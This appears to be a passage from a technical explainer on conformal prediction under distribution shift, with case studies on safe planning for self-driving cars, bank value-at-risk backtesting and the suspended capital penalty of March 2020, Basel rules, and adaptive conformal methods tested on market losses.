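Small regions need a lot of data. The positions and velocities of one car and one pedestrian on a flat road are eight numbers, and dividing each into ten bands gives 100 million regions, before counting the planned commands. By the usual rank rule, a 94% threshold needs at least 16 calibration cases in each region the car might enter. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues raise the same objection to an earlier method from this group. A new policy is also most likely to need a margin in regions the old one rarely entered.

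The plan and the margin still depend on each other. Wang and colleagues resolve this before the car moves. An inner loop finds the best plan for fixed margins, and an outer loop looks up the margins for that plan. The loops alternate until the plan and margins are consistent or the program falls back on a plan that satisfies the constraints. The coverage guarantee therefore applies from the first drive. It covers each time step separately, so the chance of at least one miss during a manoeuvre can exceed 10%.

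In a driving simulator with several pedestrians who reacted to the car, the method had a success rate above 99.5% and drove faster on average than the methods it was compared with. The assumption of gradual change remains untested on real roads. A pedestrian at the kerb may wait for a car 20 m away but step out in front of one 21 m away, which would break the assumption in a region that contains both distances.

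### Synthetic data for the conditions observed

Rahaman and colleagues address a related problem with a planner that calibrates on synthetic data for the conditions the car observes. In their experiment, the car observed the average sideways speed of two other road users over a short initial period, rather than traffic density. To save time, they had the generative model produce forecast errors directly instead of whole trajectories.

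Rahaman and colleagues ran the test in a simulated two-lane corridor, where the car had to steer around one oncoming road user while another travelled in the next lane. They created ten versions with gradually changing destinations, trained the generative model on five and tested on all ten, with a 90% coverage target. Synthetic data alone did not prevent every safety violation, but adding a shift budget kept coverage at the target and nearly eliminated collisions in all ten versions.

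Here too, fewer collisions did not mean better coverage. When the planner chose its whole route at the start, margins from a fixed dataset led to frequent collisions. When it replanned at every step, collisions became rarer, even in the versions where coverage had deteriorated. A car that replans can correct its course after a road user leaves the predicted region, in time to avoid a collision. A low collision rate can therefore hide the fact that the intervals no longer achieve their intended coverage, and this weakness would appear only when the car has no time to correct its course.

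Replanning with fresh synthetic data took less than half a second per step with 500 to 1,000 samples, which Rahaman and colleagues consider fast enough for real-time use. A time step in their simulation lasts an eighth of a second, so a real car might need faster hardware or less frequent replanning.

The guarantee holds while the car is driving, without any rounds of updates, if the budget is large enough and the planner can always find a permitted path. It does not cover shifts caused by reactions to the planner, which Rahaman and colleagues leave to future work. If the car's caution drew more drivers to cut in, their sideways speed would rise and the model could generate larger errors in response, but only after the behaviour had changed, and only if the model had been trained on drivers who cut in for that reason.

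## Bank loss forecasts in the March 2020 market crash

Banks' forecasts of their trading losses can also affect those losses. Regulators base part of a bank's capital requirement on its own forecast, so the requirement rises when markets become volatile. If many banks respond by trading less, markets can become more volatile still. Banks must also count how often the forecasts miss, and too many misses raise the requirement further. In March 2020, the largest American banks had so many misses that regulators suspended the penalty.

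Banks forecast losses with value-at-risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a stated share of days, typically 1%. If a bank's one-day 99% VaR is $50 million, the bank should lose more than that on about one trading day in 100. This VaR is in effect a one-sided prediction interval with 99% nominal coverage, containing every gain and every loss up to $50 million. A day with a larger loss is a miss, which the industry calls a backtesting exception.

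Historical simulation, a common way to calculate VaR, takes the threshold from the distribution of daily returns over the past year. This is close to split conformal prediction with past days as the calibration cases. For 250 days and a 99% target, the rank rule from the first section would pick the 249th smallest loss, which is the second largest. Coverage depends on tomorrow's loss being exchangeable with the losses of the past 250 days, which does not hold in the middle of a crash.

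### How misses raise the capital requirement

A bank's capital requirement for market risk is roughly

multiplier × (VaR + stressed VaR) + other charges.

Stressed VaR applies the same calculation to data from the most turbulent period available, which before 2020 was almost always the 2008 financial crisis. Both figures cover losses over ten days. The check on past forecasts uses a one-day VaR because a bank's portfolio can change a lot in ten days.

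Every quarter, the bank counts its exceptions over the previous 250 trading days, about a year. The multiplier is 3 if there were four or fewer and rises in steps to 4 at ten exceptions, which makes the first part of the requirement a third larger.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, an international group of bank regulators, designed this scheme in 1996. Its *Application guidance* explains the steps in the multiplier as corrections for undercoverage. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest 98% coverage. If losses follow a normal distribution, the 98th percentile is 2.05 standard deviations from the mean and the 99th is 2.33, so multiplying VaR by about 1.14 would restore 99% coverage. Multiplying the starting value of 3 by 1.14 gives about 3.4, the multiplier for five exceptions. At the top of the scale, ten exceptions suggest 96% coverage, and the same calculation, 3 × 2.33 / 1.75,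 gives 4.0. Real trading losses have fatter tails than the normal distribution, so the true correction may need to be larger.

### What a count of misses can show

Suppose that a VaR model really has 99% coverage and that each day's result is independent of the others. The number of exceptions in 250 days then follows a binomial distribution, and the chance of exactly k exceptions is

C(250, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(250 − k),

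where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. The chance of no exceptions is 0.99^250, or 8.1%. The chances of one, two, three and four are 20.5%, 25.7%, 21.5% and 13.4%. Together these add up to 89.2%, so an accurate model has a 10.8% chance of five or more exceptions and a higher multiplier.

A model with 98% coverage misses twice as often as it should. The same formula, with a miss rate of 0.02, gives it a 43.9% chance of having four or fewer exceptions and so going undetected.

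| Exceptions | Multiplier | Chance of at least this many, 99% coverage | Chance of fewer, 98% coverage | Chance of fewer, 97% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.40 | 10.8% | 43.9% | 12.8% |
| 6 | 3.50 | 4.1% | 61.6% | 23.7% |
| 7 | 3.65 | 1.4% | 76.4% | 37.5% |
| 8 | 3.75 | 0.4% | 86.9% | 52.4% |
| 9 | 3.85 | 0.1% | 93.4% | 66.3% |
| 10 or more | 4.00 | below 0.1% | 97.0% | 77.9% |

No cut-off in the table gives low rates of both false alarms and missed problems. The Basel Committee therefore uses three zones. Up to four exceptions is green, and the supervisor does nothing. Five to nine is yellow, where the multiplier should normally rise unless the bank can show that its model is sound. Ten or more is red, where the supervisor should presume that the model is faulty.

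A longer record would separate good models from bad ones more reliably. Over 1,000 days, a model with 99% coverage has about 10 exceptions and one with 98% has about 20, so a cut-off of 15 would wrongly flag about 8% of the accurate models and pass about 10% of the inaccurate ones. But 1,000 trading days take four years to collect, and a bank with a bad model would be using it all that time.

### The Kupiec and Christoffersen tests

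Two standard statistical tests make more use of the same record. Paul Kupiec's test, from 1995, asks whether the observed miss rate is compatible with the promised one. With x misses in n days and a promised miss rate p, it compares how likely the record is under the observed rate x/n with how likely it is under p:

LR = 2 × [x ln(x / np) + (n − x) ln((n − x) / (n − np))].

LR is zero when the two rates are equal and grows as they diverge. If the model is accurate, LR exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time in large samples, so an analyst who accepts that rate of false alarms rejects the model when LR is above 3.84. Over 250 days, a 99% VaR model has an LR of 3.56 with six misses and 5.50 with seven, so the test rejects it at seven or more misses. The test also rejects a model with no misses (LR = 5.03), because its VaR is probably too high. The capital rule does not penalize that error.

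The 5% figure is only approximate because so few misses are expected. Under the binomial distribution, an accurate model has an 8.1% chance of no misses and a 1.4% chance of seven or more, so the test wrongly rejects it 9.5% of the time. The test also accepts a model with 98% coverage about three times in four.

Kupiec's test does not account for when misses occur. Six misses in a year give the same LR whether they are spread out or fall within a fortnight, although the cluster could ruin a bank that would withstand the same misses spread over the year. Peter Christoffersen's 1998 test checks for such clusters by estimating the chance of a miss after a day with a miss and after a day without one. If misses are independent, the two chances should be equal.

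Suppose that six misses in 250 days come in two runs of three. Four of the six misses are followed by another miss (67%). Of the 243 days without a miss that have a next day on record, two are followed by a miss (0.8%). The same kind of likelihood comparison gives a statistic of 25.7, far above the critical value of 3.84. If no two of the six misses fall on consecutive days, the statistic is 0.3. Adding this statistic to Kupiec's LR gives a joint test of the miss rate and independence, with a critical value of 5.99.

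This version of the test compares each day only with the day before, so it would not detect six misses on alternate days within two weeks. Both tests also use data from one bank at a time, so neither can detect that many banks missed on the same days.

### Fifty-seven exceptions at nine banks

*Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crash* (Abboud, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), a study by Federal Reserve staff, uses confidential data from 25 banks. It reports that the nine systemically important banks in the group had 57 exceptions in the first quarter of 2020, an average of 6.3 each. The quarter had 62 trading days, so accurate models should have produced about 0.6 per bank. Average coverage was about 90%. By the binomial formula, an accurate model would have six or more exceptions in about one quarter out of 26,000.

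That calculation assumes the days are independent, but these misses were not. They jumped at the beginning of March at both large and smaller banks, and stayed frequent until near the end of the month. Losses on credit contributed to 50 of the 57 exceptions, losses on interest rates to 32 and losses on shares to 20, so many exceptions involved more than one market.

The nine records are therefore much weaker evidence against the banks' models than nine independent failures would be. But the capital rule applies to each bank separately, so a single market event can raise the multiplier at all of them at once. This is also when banks find it hardest to take over business that another bank gives up.

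Abboud and colleagues also compared the size of the market moves with those of 2007 to 2009. The VIX, an index of expected share-price volatility, rose by 24.9 points on its worst day, 3.6 times the 99th percentile of daily rises in the earlier crisis. The S&P 500 share index fell by 12% on its worst day, compared with a 1st percentile of −6% in the earlier crisis. Both comparisons exaggerate the difference, because they measure the worst day of 2020 against a level that markets passed on seven or eight days of the earlier crisis. The S&P 500's worst daily fall in 2008 was about 9%, so its worst fall in March 2020 was about a third larger.

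### How simple models would have done

To find out whether the banks' models were at fault, Abboud and colleagues ran simpler models on index portfolios over the same quarter. One was historical simulation. The other was GARCH(1,1), a standard volatility model that reacts faster because it gives recent days more weight:

tomorrow's variance = constant + α × (today's surprise)² + β × today's estimated variance.

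| Model | S&P 500 | Treasury bonds | Corporate bonds | Equal mix of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical simulation | 8 | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Historical simulation, data a week old | 10 | 4 | 8 | 9 |
| GARCH, parameters updated daily | 5 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| GARCH, parameters updated every two weeks | 5 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| GARCH, parameters from 2019 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| GARCH, parameters from 2019, data a week old | 8 | 2 | 8 | 11 |

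Each figure is the number of exceptions in the quarter. For the mixed portfolio, the range is 6 to 11, and the banks' average of 6.3 is near the lower end. In five of the six rows, the mixed portfolio had more exceptions than any of its parts. A likely reason is that government bonds usually rise when shares fall, so a VaR for the mix assumes that gains on one will offset some of the losses on the other, which did not happen for part of March.

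Banks sometimes take days to load new prices into their models. With week-old data, the GARCH model with fixed parameters missed 11 times instead of 9. Keeping the parameters fixed had alone raised the number of misses from 6 to 9.

The parameters mattered because volatility began to behave differently. Estimated on the year to 6 March, α was 0.286 and β was 0.587. On the year to 28 March, they were 0.394 and 0.602. A portfolio with an estimated daily volatility of 1% has a VaR of 2.33%, so a 4% loss would exceed it whatever the parameters. Ignoring the constant term, the next day's VaR would then rise to 5.3% with the earlier parameters and 6.1% with the later ones. Historical simulation would barely react, because one new largest loss among 250 only raises the second-largest loss to the previous largest.

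The sum of α and β determines how long a shock lasts. It rose from 0.87 to almost 1.00, which increased the time for half of a jump in variance to fade from about five days to months. These estimates are rough, since the change in α is about as large as the standard error of the later estimate. Nobody could have known the later values before the crash that produced them.

Abboud and colleagues conclude that market conditions caused most of the exceptions and that the banks' models were not seriously deficient. The table supports the narrower point that ordinary alternative models would also have failed the test. Even the best model in the table had six exceptions, enough for a multiplier of 3.5.

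The banks' value-at-risk (VaR) forecasts missed about as often as those of a GARCH model run on three indices, but this is weak evidence that the banks' models were good. Underestimating VaR costs a bank more than overestimating it, so banks tend to set it high, and Abboud and colleagues acknowledge that this caution may have reduced the number of exceptions. If the banks started with wider intervals than the GARCH model and still missed as often, their forecasts adapted less well. The portfolios also differed, because a bank's trading book contains hedges and derivatives that the three indices do not represent. Running GARCH on each bank's own daily profits and losses would be a more direct test. Abboud and colleagues do not report this test for March 2020, but they cite earlier work by O'Brien and Szerszeń in which the method often outperformed the banks' models.

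### The suspended penalty

Without intervention, the exceptions would have raised market-risk capital requirements by about $3.3 billion, or 9% of the resulting total. In March and April 2020, regulators allowed banks to keep the multiplier that applied on 31 December 2019. The OCC's *Market Risk* (2020), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, confirmed this on 1 May. The option lasted until 30 September.

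Meanwhile, regulators collected data on the causes of the exceptions. They then stopped counting exceptions that occurred from 6 to 27 March, a window of 16 trading days. Exceptions outside the window still counted, because regulators traced most of them to month-end valuation adjustments or to risks specific to one bank.

Scott O'Malia, head of the derivatives industry's trade association ISDA, described other countries' measures in a commentary that spring, *A Pro-cyclical Problem*. He wrote that Canada, Switzerland and the UK had all moved to soften the multiplier's effect, and that Swiss regulators had frozen it from 1 February to 1 July. The European Central Bank instead reduced a separate multiplier for weaknesses in a bank's risk management. O'Malia objected that this second multiplier does not depend on exceptions and differs from bank to bank, and he asked for a change in EU law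 that would let supervisors suspend the automatic increase.

### Was the relief justified?

The case for the relief is that the multiplier is meant to compensate for a bad model. If every reasonable model fails on the same days, a higher multiplier penalises banks for the state of the market. The Basel Committee anticipated this in its guidance, which distinguishes a correctable problem in a model from a bout of volatility that "nearly all models may fail to predict". Supervisors may waive the increase in the yellow zone.

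Regulators also feared that if the penalty raised banks' capital requirements while they were taking losses, banks would lend less and stop making markets, which would deepen the downturn. The multiplier would also have corrected the same error twice. VaR rose once the March losses entered the banks' data, but the exceptions would have stayed in the 250-day count for another year, keeping the multiplier high when VaR was no longer too low.

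The largest banks made money from trading overall in March 2020, even though their loss forecasts failed that month. The backtest uses a hypothetical profit or loss, which assumes that the bank holds the previous day's portfolio unchanged all day and excludes fees and new trades. Trading volumes surged that month, and the banks earned more from new trades than they lost on their existing positions.

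That income is weak evidence of the forecasts' accuracy, because the forecasts cover only existing positions. A bank also cannot rely on earning it in the next crisis. In 2008, trading volumes fell sharply and banks made large trading losses. The guidance warns that fee income can hide a fault in a risk model, so it recommends testing the model against hypothetical results.

The opposing view is that regulators suspended the test when it mattered. An interval for extreme losses is most useful in a crash, and a backtest that excludes crashes checks only whether the interval works in calm markets. If banks expect regulators to forgive misses that all banks share, they have less reason to invest in models that adapt quickly and some reason to use the same models as other banks.

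The way regulators granted the relief strengthens this objection. They excluded exceptions by date, so a bank with week-old data was treated the same as one with an up-to-date model, even though that choice made the difference between 6 misses and 11 in the simple comparison. The guidance also requires supervisors to apply an automatic increase in the red zone except in "the most extraordinary circumstances". The average of 6.3 exceptions is in the yellow zone, where supervisors have more discretion, but the published figures do not show whether any bank reached the red zone threshold of ten.

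On the available evidence, the timing argument is stronger, because the higher multiplier would have taken effect after the forecasts had already adjusted. The existing buffer also seems to have been ample. The nine banks' losses on all 57 exception days came to $6.3 billion, while the figures for the relief imply total market-risk capital of about $33 billion at the banks subject to the rule. One reason for caution is that Abboud and colleagues worked for one of the regulators that granted the relief, and outsiders cannot check most of their data. Instead of excusing all banks, supervisors could have excused only the misses that a simple model that adjusts promptly would also have had on the same bank's results. Another approach is to adjust the forecast itself after each miss, as the adaptive methods in the next case do.

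### Expected shortfall

VaR also does not measure how large the losses beyond its threshold are, a weakness that counting misses cannot reveal. Suppose a desk's five worst losses in 200 days are $4, $5, $6, $7 and $8 million. If the largest had been $38 million instead, the number of misses would be the same, and a VaR set at the fifth-worst loss would still be $4 million.

Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst cases. International standards set it at the 97.5% level, so in this example it is the average of the five worst losses, which is $6 million in the first case and $12 million in the second. For normally distributed losses, expected shortfall at 97.5% is 2.34 standard deviations, almost the same as a 99% VaR. Switching from VaR to expected shortfall therefore barely changes the requirement for a portfolio with normal losses, but raises it for one with rare, very large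 losses.

Under the new standards, known as the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book, banks also calculate expected shortfall only for stressed conditions. The measure no longer reflects current volatility, so the requirement should rise less in a crash than it does under the present mix of current and stressed VaR.

Supervisors will still test the models by counting VaR exceptions. An average of rare losses is hard to check directly because a year contains only about six days in the worst 2.5%, and one extreme day can dominate their average. A bank-wide multiplier remains, starting at 1.5 and rising to 2, again an increase of a third.

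Each trading desk must also pass its own backtest. A desk that fails must switch from its internal model to a standardised formula, which usually requires more capital. The international limit is 12 exceptions a year at the 99% level, with a second limit at 97.5%. The 99% limit is lenient in normal times. By the binomial formula, a desk with true coverage of 97% would stay within it in 96% of years. In a crash, however, many desks could exceed it together. Abboud and colleagues note that the standards let supervisors adjust the multiplier and let desks that fail keep their models in such periods, so supervisors could face the same decision as in 2020.

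### The American proposal of March 2026

The United States has not yet adopted these standards. On 19 March 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation proposed rules to do so, after an earlier attempt in 2023. The law firm Simpson Thacher describes the market-risk part in *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026). The standardised formula would be the default, and a desk could use its own model only with approval and after passing two quarterly tests:

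- **Backtesting** compares the desk's VaR with actual and hypothetical results over 250 days, at more than one confidence level.
- **Profit and loss attribution** checks whether the risk model's estimates of gains and losses agree closely enough with those of the model that the bank uses for its accounts.

For the first three years, failing the attribution test would have no automatic consequences. Even during that period, though, a desk that failed backtesting would have to stop using its model as soon as the regulators finished their quarterly review, and could use it again only after fixing the problem and passing both tests.

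ISDA's *US Basel III Endgame* (2026), based on data from the eight American banks that regulators class as systemically important worldwide, estimates that market-risk capital would rise by about 30% if banks used models where they currently have approval, and by 89% if they used the standardised formula throughout. If all the modelled desks failed backtesting at once, market-risk capital would therefore increase by about 45% (1.89 / 1.30). That is an extreme case, and ISDA has an interest in lower requirements, but the increase would be far larger than the one regulators prevented in 2020, which was $3.3 billion, or about a tenth of market-risk capital.

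Critics disagree about whether the change would raise or lower market-risk capital, and by how much. Better Markets (2026), a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objected to what it called "reckless and unjustified reductions" in market-risk capital and to greater reliance on internal models. Simpson Thacher reports that capital requirements for trading-related activities would rise by 9.2%, although total requirements for the banks concerned would fall by 2.4%. Part of the disagreement seems to come from the choice of baseline, since a requirement can be higher than under current American rules but lower than under the international standard or the 2023 proposal.

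The Federal Reserve accepted comments until 18 June 2026. The proposal had no implementation deadline. In *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*, Bautzer and Wilkes (2026) expected this to make it harder for risk teams to get the resources to prepare. *Fed set to finalize 'Basel' bank capital rules by end of year* (Schroeder, 2026) reports that on 1 December the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, told Congress that the central bank should vote on a final version by the end of the month. Until a final rule takes effect, American banks remain under the existing system, in which a fifth exception raises the multiplier from 3 to 3.4.

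## Intervals that adjust after each miss, tested on market losses

Adaptive conformal inference changes the forecast, starting the day after each miss. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) introduced the method for data that arrive one case at a time and whose distribution may keep changing. The capital rule for banks, by comparison, makes a bank hold more capital if its forecasts miss too often but doesn't change the forecasts.

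The method sets each day's threshold from past nonconformity scores, as usual. But instead of the tolerated miss rate α, it uses a working rate that it updates after every outcome:

new working rate = old working rate + γ × (α − miss),

where "miss" is 1 if the interval missed and 0 if it held, and γ is the step size.

With a 1% target miss rate, a step of 0.005 and a working rate that starts at 1%, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.005 × 0.99 = 0.00495, from 1% to 0.505%, which widens the next interval. Each covered day raises the rate by 0.005 × 0.01 = 0.00005, so 99 covered days restore it to 1%. The rate holds steady only if about one day in 100 is a miss.

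With 250 past days as the calibration set, the first miss moves VaR from the third-largest past loss to the second-largest. A second miss on the next day lowers the rate to 0.01% and moves VaR to the largest past loss. A third makes the rate negative, and the method returns an infinite interval for the next 97 trading days.

### A guarantee for any sequence of losses

Gibbs and Candès prove that over T days, the observed miss rate differs from α by at most

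(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ),

where α₁ is the starting rate. This holds for any sequence of data, including a market crash. The proof uses the fact that the working rate can never move more than one step outside the range from 0 to 1. Below 0, the interval is infinite and cannot miss, so the rate must rise. Above 1, the interval is empty and always misses, so the rate must fall. The rate also records the running difference between expected and actual misses, so that difference stays limited too.

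For a 1% target over 250 days, the bound is 0.995 / 1.25 = 0.80 with a step of 0.005, and 1.04 / 12.5 = 0.083 with a step of 0.05. A miss rate of 80% would satisfy the bound with the smaller step, and 9% would satisfy it with the larger one, so the bound barely limits the miss rate in a single year. With the smaller step, the bound would take about 80 years of trading days to shrink to one percentage point.

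The bound is this loose because it treats too many and too few misses alike, and nearly all of its width allows for too few. The same proof gives a much tighter limit on the number of misses:

αT + α₁/γ + 1.

Over 250 days, this limit allows at most five misses with a step of 0.005 and three with a step of 0.05. But the limit holds only if intervals can be infinite, and no bank can hold capital against an infinite loss. A bank that capped its VaR at the largest past loss would lose the guarantee. Useless forecasts can also meet the long-run guarantee, since intervals that were infinite on 99 of every 100 days and empty on the other would have exactly 99% coverage.

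### Choosing the step

A large step adapts quickly but makes the intervals unstable. With a 1% target and a step of 0.05, one miss lowers the working rate from 1% to −3.95%, and the interval stays infinite for 79 trading days. With a very small step, the method barely adapts. Gibbs and Candès show that the best step grows with the square root of how fast the ideal working rate changes, and nobody knows that speed in advance. They used a step of 0.005 in their experiments, but with a 10% target, where a miss lowers the rate only to 9.55%. At a 1% target, a miss with the same step cuts the rate roughly in half.

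Later methods avoid having to choose one step size by running several in parallel. Cuonzo and Deliu (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Intervals with Tail-Specific Guarantees*, describe one such method, DtACI, which gives more weight to the step sizes that have recently performed best. They also argue for a separate guarantee on each side of an interval. If all the misses of a two-sided interval with 98% coverage were on the loss side, a bank that expected losses to exceed its forecast on 1% of days would see this happen on 2%.

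### Early tests on shares and crypto-assets

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on daily volatility forecasts for 12 shares, using a GARCH model and a 90% coverage target. With a fixed miss rate, the intervals failed badly for some shares, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae in the 2008 crisis. The adaptive version performed well for all 12. However, the published coverage is an average over 500 trading days, which can hide a short failure. If the intervals missed on 20 days in a row and on 10% of the other 480, the average would fall only to 86.4%.

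In a larger test, Fantazzini (2024), *Adaptive Conformal Inference for computing Market Risk Measures*, applied four adaptive methods to 4,000 crypto-assets with prices from 2010 to January 2024. For a 1% VaR, the adaptive methods had average miss rates between 0.92% and 0.96%, compared with 1.27% for GARCH. They also produced forecasts for every asset, while GARCH estimation failed for 96. But their advantage was smaller in the group of assets with the highest market value, where GARCH missed on 0.88% of days and the adaptive methods on 0.81% to 0.95%.

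GARCH nevertheless had the best average rank of the six models on quantile loss, at 2.2, compared with 3.4 to 4.3 for the adaptive methods. Quantile loss penalises both unused margin and losses beyond VaR, here at a ratio of 1 to 99. A forecast can miss on the right number of days and still be too high in calm markets and too low in turbulent ones.

### Weighting past days by their likeness to the present

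Adaptive conformal inference has this timing problem by design. It widens the interval only after a miss, so the bank has already taken the loss when the extra protection arrives. Schmitt (2026), in *Taming Tail Risk in Financial Markets*, proposed regime-weighted calibration, which tries to widen the interval as soon as market conditions change:

1. Take a VaR forecast from any model.
2. For each past day, compute the actual loss minus that day's forecast.
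3. Give each past day a weight that depends on its age and on how closely the market then resembled the market now.
4. Take the weighted 99th percentile of the differences, with a small allowance for the new day, and add it to today's forecast.

The weight is

e^(−λ × age) × e^(−d² / 2h²),

where d measures the difference in market conditions, λ sets how fast old days lose influence, and h sets how similar a day must be to count. Schmitt describes market conditions by the volatility of the past 21 days and the average size of price moves over the past five. Suppose λ is 0.005, h is 1 and the market is turbulent. A calm day 20 days ago, two standard deviations away from present conditions, has a weight of 0.90 × 0.14 = 0.12. An equally turbulent day 250 days ago has a weight of 0.29, so it counts more than twice as much.

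Unlike the weights for covariate shift, the regime weights are a rule of thumb and do not restore the exact guarantee. Schmitt proves that if each day's forecast error is independent of the others given the market conditions, the miss rate exceeds the target by at most twice the weighted average total variation distance between past and present errors. Even an average distance of 0.02 would allow a 5% miss rate when the target is 1%. Regime weighting also lacks the long-run guarantee of the feedback methods.

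Schmitt tested the methods on an index of American shares over 1,751 test days from January 2018 to December 2024. The table shows results for two underlying models, historical simulation over 500 days and GARCH. "Stress" means the 20% of days with the highest recent volatility, and VaR is the average forecast as a percentage of the portfolio's value. The sliding window weights all recent days equally, and time weighting weights them only by age. Conformal PID is a feedback method that also responds to the accumulated excess of misses.

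| Adjustment, 1% target | Historical simulation: misses | In stress | VaR | GARCH: misses | In stress | VaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.83% | – | 3.41% | 1.94% | – | 2.60% |
| Sliding window | 1.71% | 3.14% | 4.30% | 0.97% | 0.57% | 3.29% |
| Adaptive conformal inference | 1.48% | 2.29% | 4.57% | 1.14% | 0.29% | 3.30% |
| DtACI | 1.88% | 2.00% | 3.25% | 1.54% | 0.57% | 2.99% |
| Conformal PID | 1.48% | 1.71% | 3.65% | 1.09% | 0.57% | 3.42% |
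| Time weighting | 0.86% | 1.14% | 4.93% | 0.86% | 0.57% | 3.25% |
| Regime weighting | 0.63% | 0.86% | 5.21% | 0.63% | 0.57% | 3.81% |

With historical simulation, regime weighting reduced the miss rate in stress to 0.86%, compared with 2.29% for adaptive conformal inference. The stress group has about 350 days, so these rates correspond to three misses and eight, when an accurate model would have three or four. Schmitt found that regime weighting also had the lower average miss rate across 16 other portfolios (0.82%, compared with 1.64%). But these all held American shares over the same seven years, so they are far from 16 independent tests.

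Some of the improvement came from higher forecasts. Regime weighting's average VaR was 14% higher than adaptive conformal inference's, and its overall miss rate was below the target. Schmitt does not compare the methods at equal average VaR. Time weighting, which doesn't use market conditions, achieved most of the same reduction in stress misses. Regime weighting also can't predict the first day of a crash, because its measures of market conditions come from past prices.

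Changing the underlying model helped more than changing the adjustment. GARCH with adaptive conformal inference missed on 1.14% of all days and 0.29% of stress days, and its average VaR was more than a third lower than that of historical simulation with regime weighting. GARCH already responds to volatility, so adding regime weighting mostly made the VaR higher than necessary. With GARCH, the miss rate across the 16 portfolios differed from the target by an average of 0.11 percentage points under adaptive conformal inference and 0.47 under regime weighting, even though regime weighting's VaR was 16% higher.

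Feedback also worked better when the target miss rate was less extreme. At a target of 2.5%, adaptive conformal inference with historical simulation missed on an average of 2.05% of stress days across the 16 portfolios. This may be because misses were more frequent, which gave the method more information to act on. DtACI's high miss rates at the 1% target fit this explanation, since Schmitt attributes them partly to its 252-day calibration window, which contains only two or three losses beyond the 99th percentile.

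Regime weighting did have an advantage with a third model, built from decision trees. Regime weighting missed on 0.80% of days with an average VaR of 3.13%, while adaptive conformal inference missed on 1.14% with a VaR of 3.79%. Schmitt recommends time weighting as the default and regime weighting for models that adapt slowly.

### When the volatility measure lags behind

A method that widens intervals when volatility rises depends on its measure of volatility. Zhong (2026), in *Proxy-Reliance Control in Conformal Recalibration of One-Sided Value-at-Risk*, examined what happens when that measure, the proxy, reacts too little in a crisis. Zhong's correction to a VaR forecast is

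c × v^ρ,

where c comes from calibration, v is the volatility proxy, and ρ sets how much the correction depends on it. With ρ = 0, the correction does not respond to volatility, and with ρ = 1 it is fully proportional. Suppose the right correction on a stressful day is 3 percentage points, but the proxy shows only 40% of its proper value. With ρ = 1, the correction shrinks to 1.2 points. With ρ = 0.5, it shrinks to 1.9 points, and with ρ = 0 it stays at 3.

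Zhong tested this on six exchange-traded funds covering shares, government bonds and gold, with 10,380 daily forecasts and a 5% target. Zhong simulated a slow proxy by cutting its value to 40% on stressful days.

| Historical simulation | Misses in stress, accurate proxy | Misses in stress, slow proxy |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 17.2% | 17.2% |
| ρ = 0 | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| ρ = 1 | 6.2% | 8.7% |
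| ρ chosen automatically for stress | 7.0% | 8.9% |

Relying fully on the proxy worked better when the proxy was accurate but worse when it was slow. With the accurate proxy, the overall miss rate was 5.0% for both ρ = 0 and ρ = 1, so checking average coverage would not have distinguished them. With the slow proxy, choosing ρ automatically from past data gave the highest miss rate of the three corrections. Because the proxy's failure was artificial, the experiment shows how much damage such an error would do but not how often it happens.

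### Detecting a new market regime

A model can also stop working while volatility stays normal, and then neither correction would respond. Sanderink (2026), in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, studied a model that ranks up to 100 American shares linked to AI by their expected return over the next 20 trading days. Its ranking skill fell to about zero in 2024 without an unusual rise in volatility. A second model estimated how wrong each share's rank was likely to be, which helped identify the shares the first model would misjudge.

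Averaging the estimates over all shares did not reveal when the first model was failing as a whole. As a detector of bad days, the average had an AUROC of about 0.55 over 1,865 days, close to the 0.5 expected from chance. Sanderink proves a limit that explains this. If δ is the total variation distance between the inputs in a good and a bad regime, no detector that uses only the uncertainty estimates can exceed a balanced accuracy of

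(1 + δ) / 2.

Balanced accuracy averages the share of good periods and the share of bad periods that the detector identifies correctly. When only the relation between inputs and outcomes changes, δ is zero and the limit is 50%. The same limit applies to the familiarity tests used for sepsis and cancer, because they too depend only on inputs.

Sanderink confirmed the pattern on photographs. Average uncertainty over batches of 10,000 images detected damaged images well (AUROC 0.955) but performed exactly at chance when only the labels changed.

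A monitor based mainly on the ranking model's past results reached an AUROC of 0.721. However, each result takes 20 trading days to arrive, and Sanderink acknowledges that much of the score reflects persistence, because good and bad periods tend to last. The monitor scored only 0.523 at predicting whether the current day's ranking would turn out badly. A faster version that used the first five days of returns scored 0.796 on a different task, detecting when the model's accuracy broke down.

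In a simulation, trading only when the monitor was favourable reduced the Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, from 2.73 to 1.93. It did not reduce the largest fall in value during a difficult stretch of 2024, which was 7.4% either way. Detecting this kind of change therefore requires outcomes, but they may arrive too late to be of much use.

### When the method could work in medicine or driving

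Adaptive conformal inference suits tasks where outcomes arrive soon and the user can survive the misses. Daily trading usually meets both conditions, because a bank knows its loss by the evening and holds capital to absorb it.

When outcomes arrive late, the intervals can keep missing before the first correction. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* shows that a related method keeps its guarantee when outcomes arrive up to D rounds late, but that the step-size terms in the guarantee grow by a factor of D.

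By the same reasoning as in *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026), a 20-day delay would raise the limit from five misses in 250 days to 24. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) describes running n copies of an algorithm in turn as another way to handle a delay of n rounds. Each copy then receives the outcome of one forecast before making the next, but it learns from only one case in n. With a 20-day delay, each copy would have 12 or 13 cases a year.

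A sensor that measures glucose every few minutes shows within the hour whether a half-hour forecast held, and a modest miss is usually harmless if the sensor also has an alarm. The lung cancer system's outcomes take 24 months, so a hospital that assessed one patient a day would have assessed about 730 before it learned the first outcome, and it could not undo an early release. Sepsis outcomes arrive within days, but an alert can lead to treatment that prevents the predicted illness, so the outcome no longer shows whether the forecast was right.

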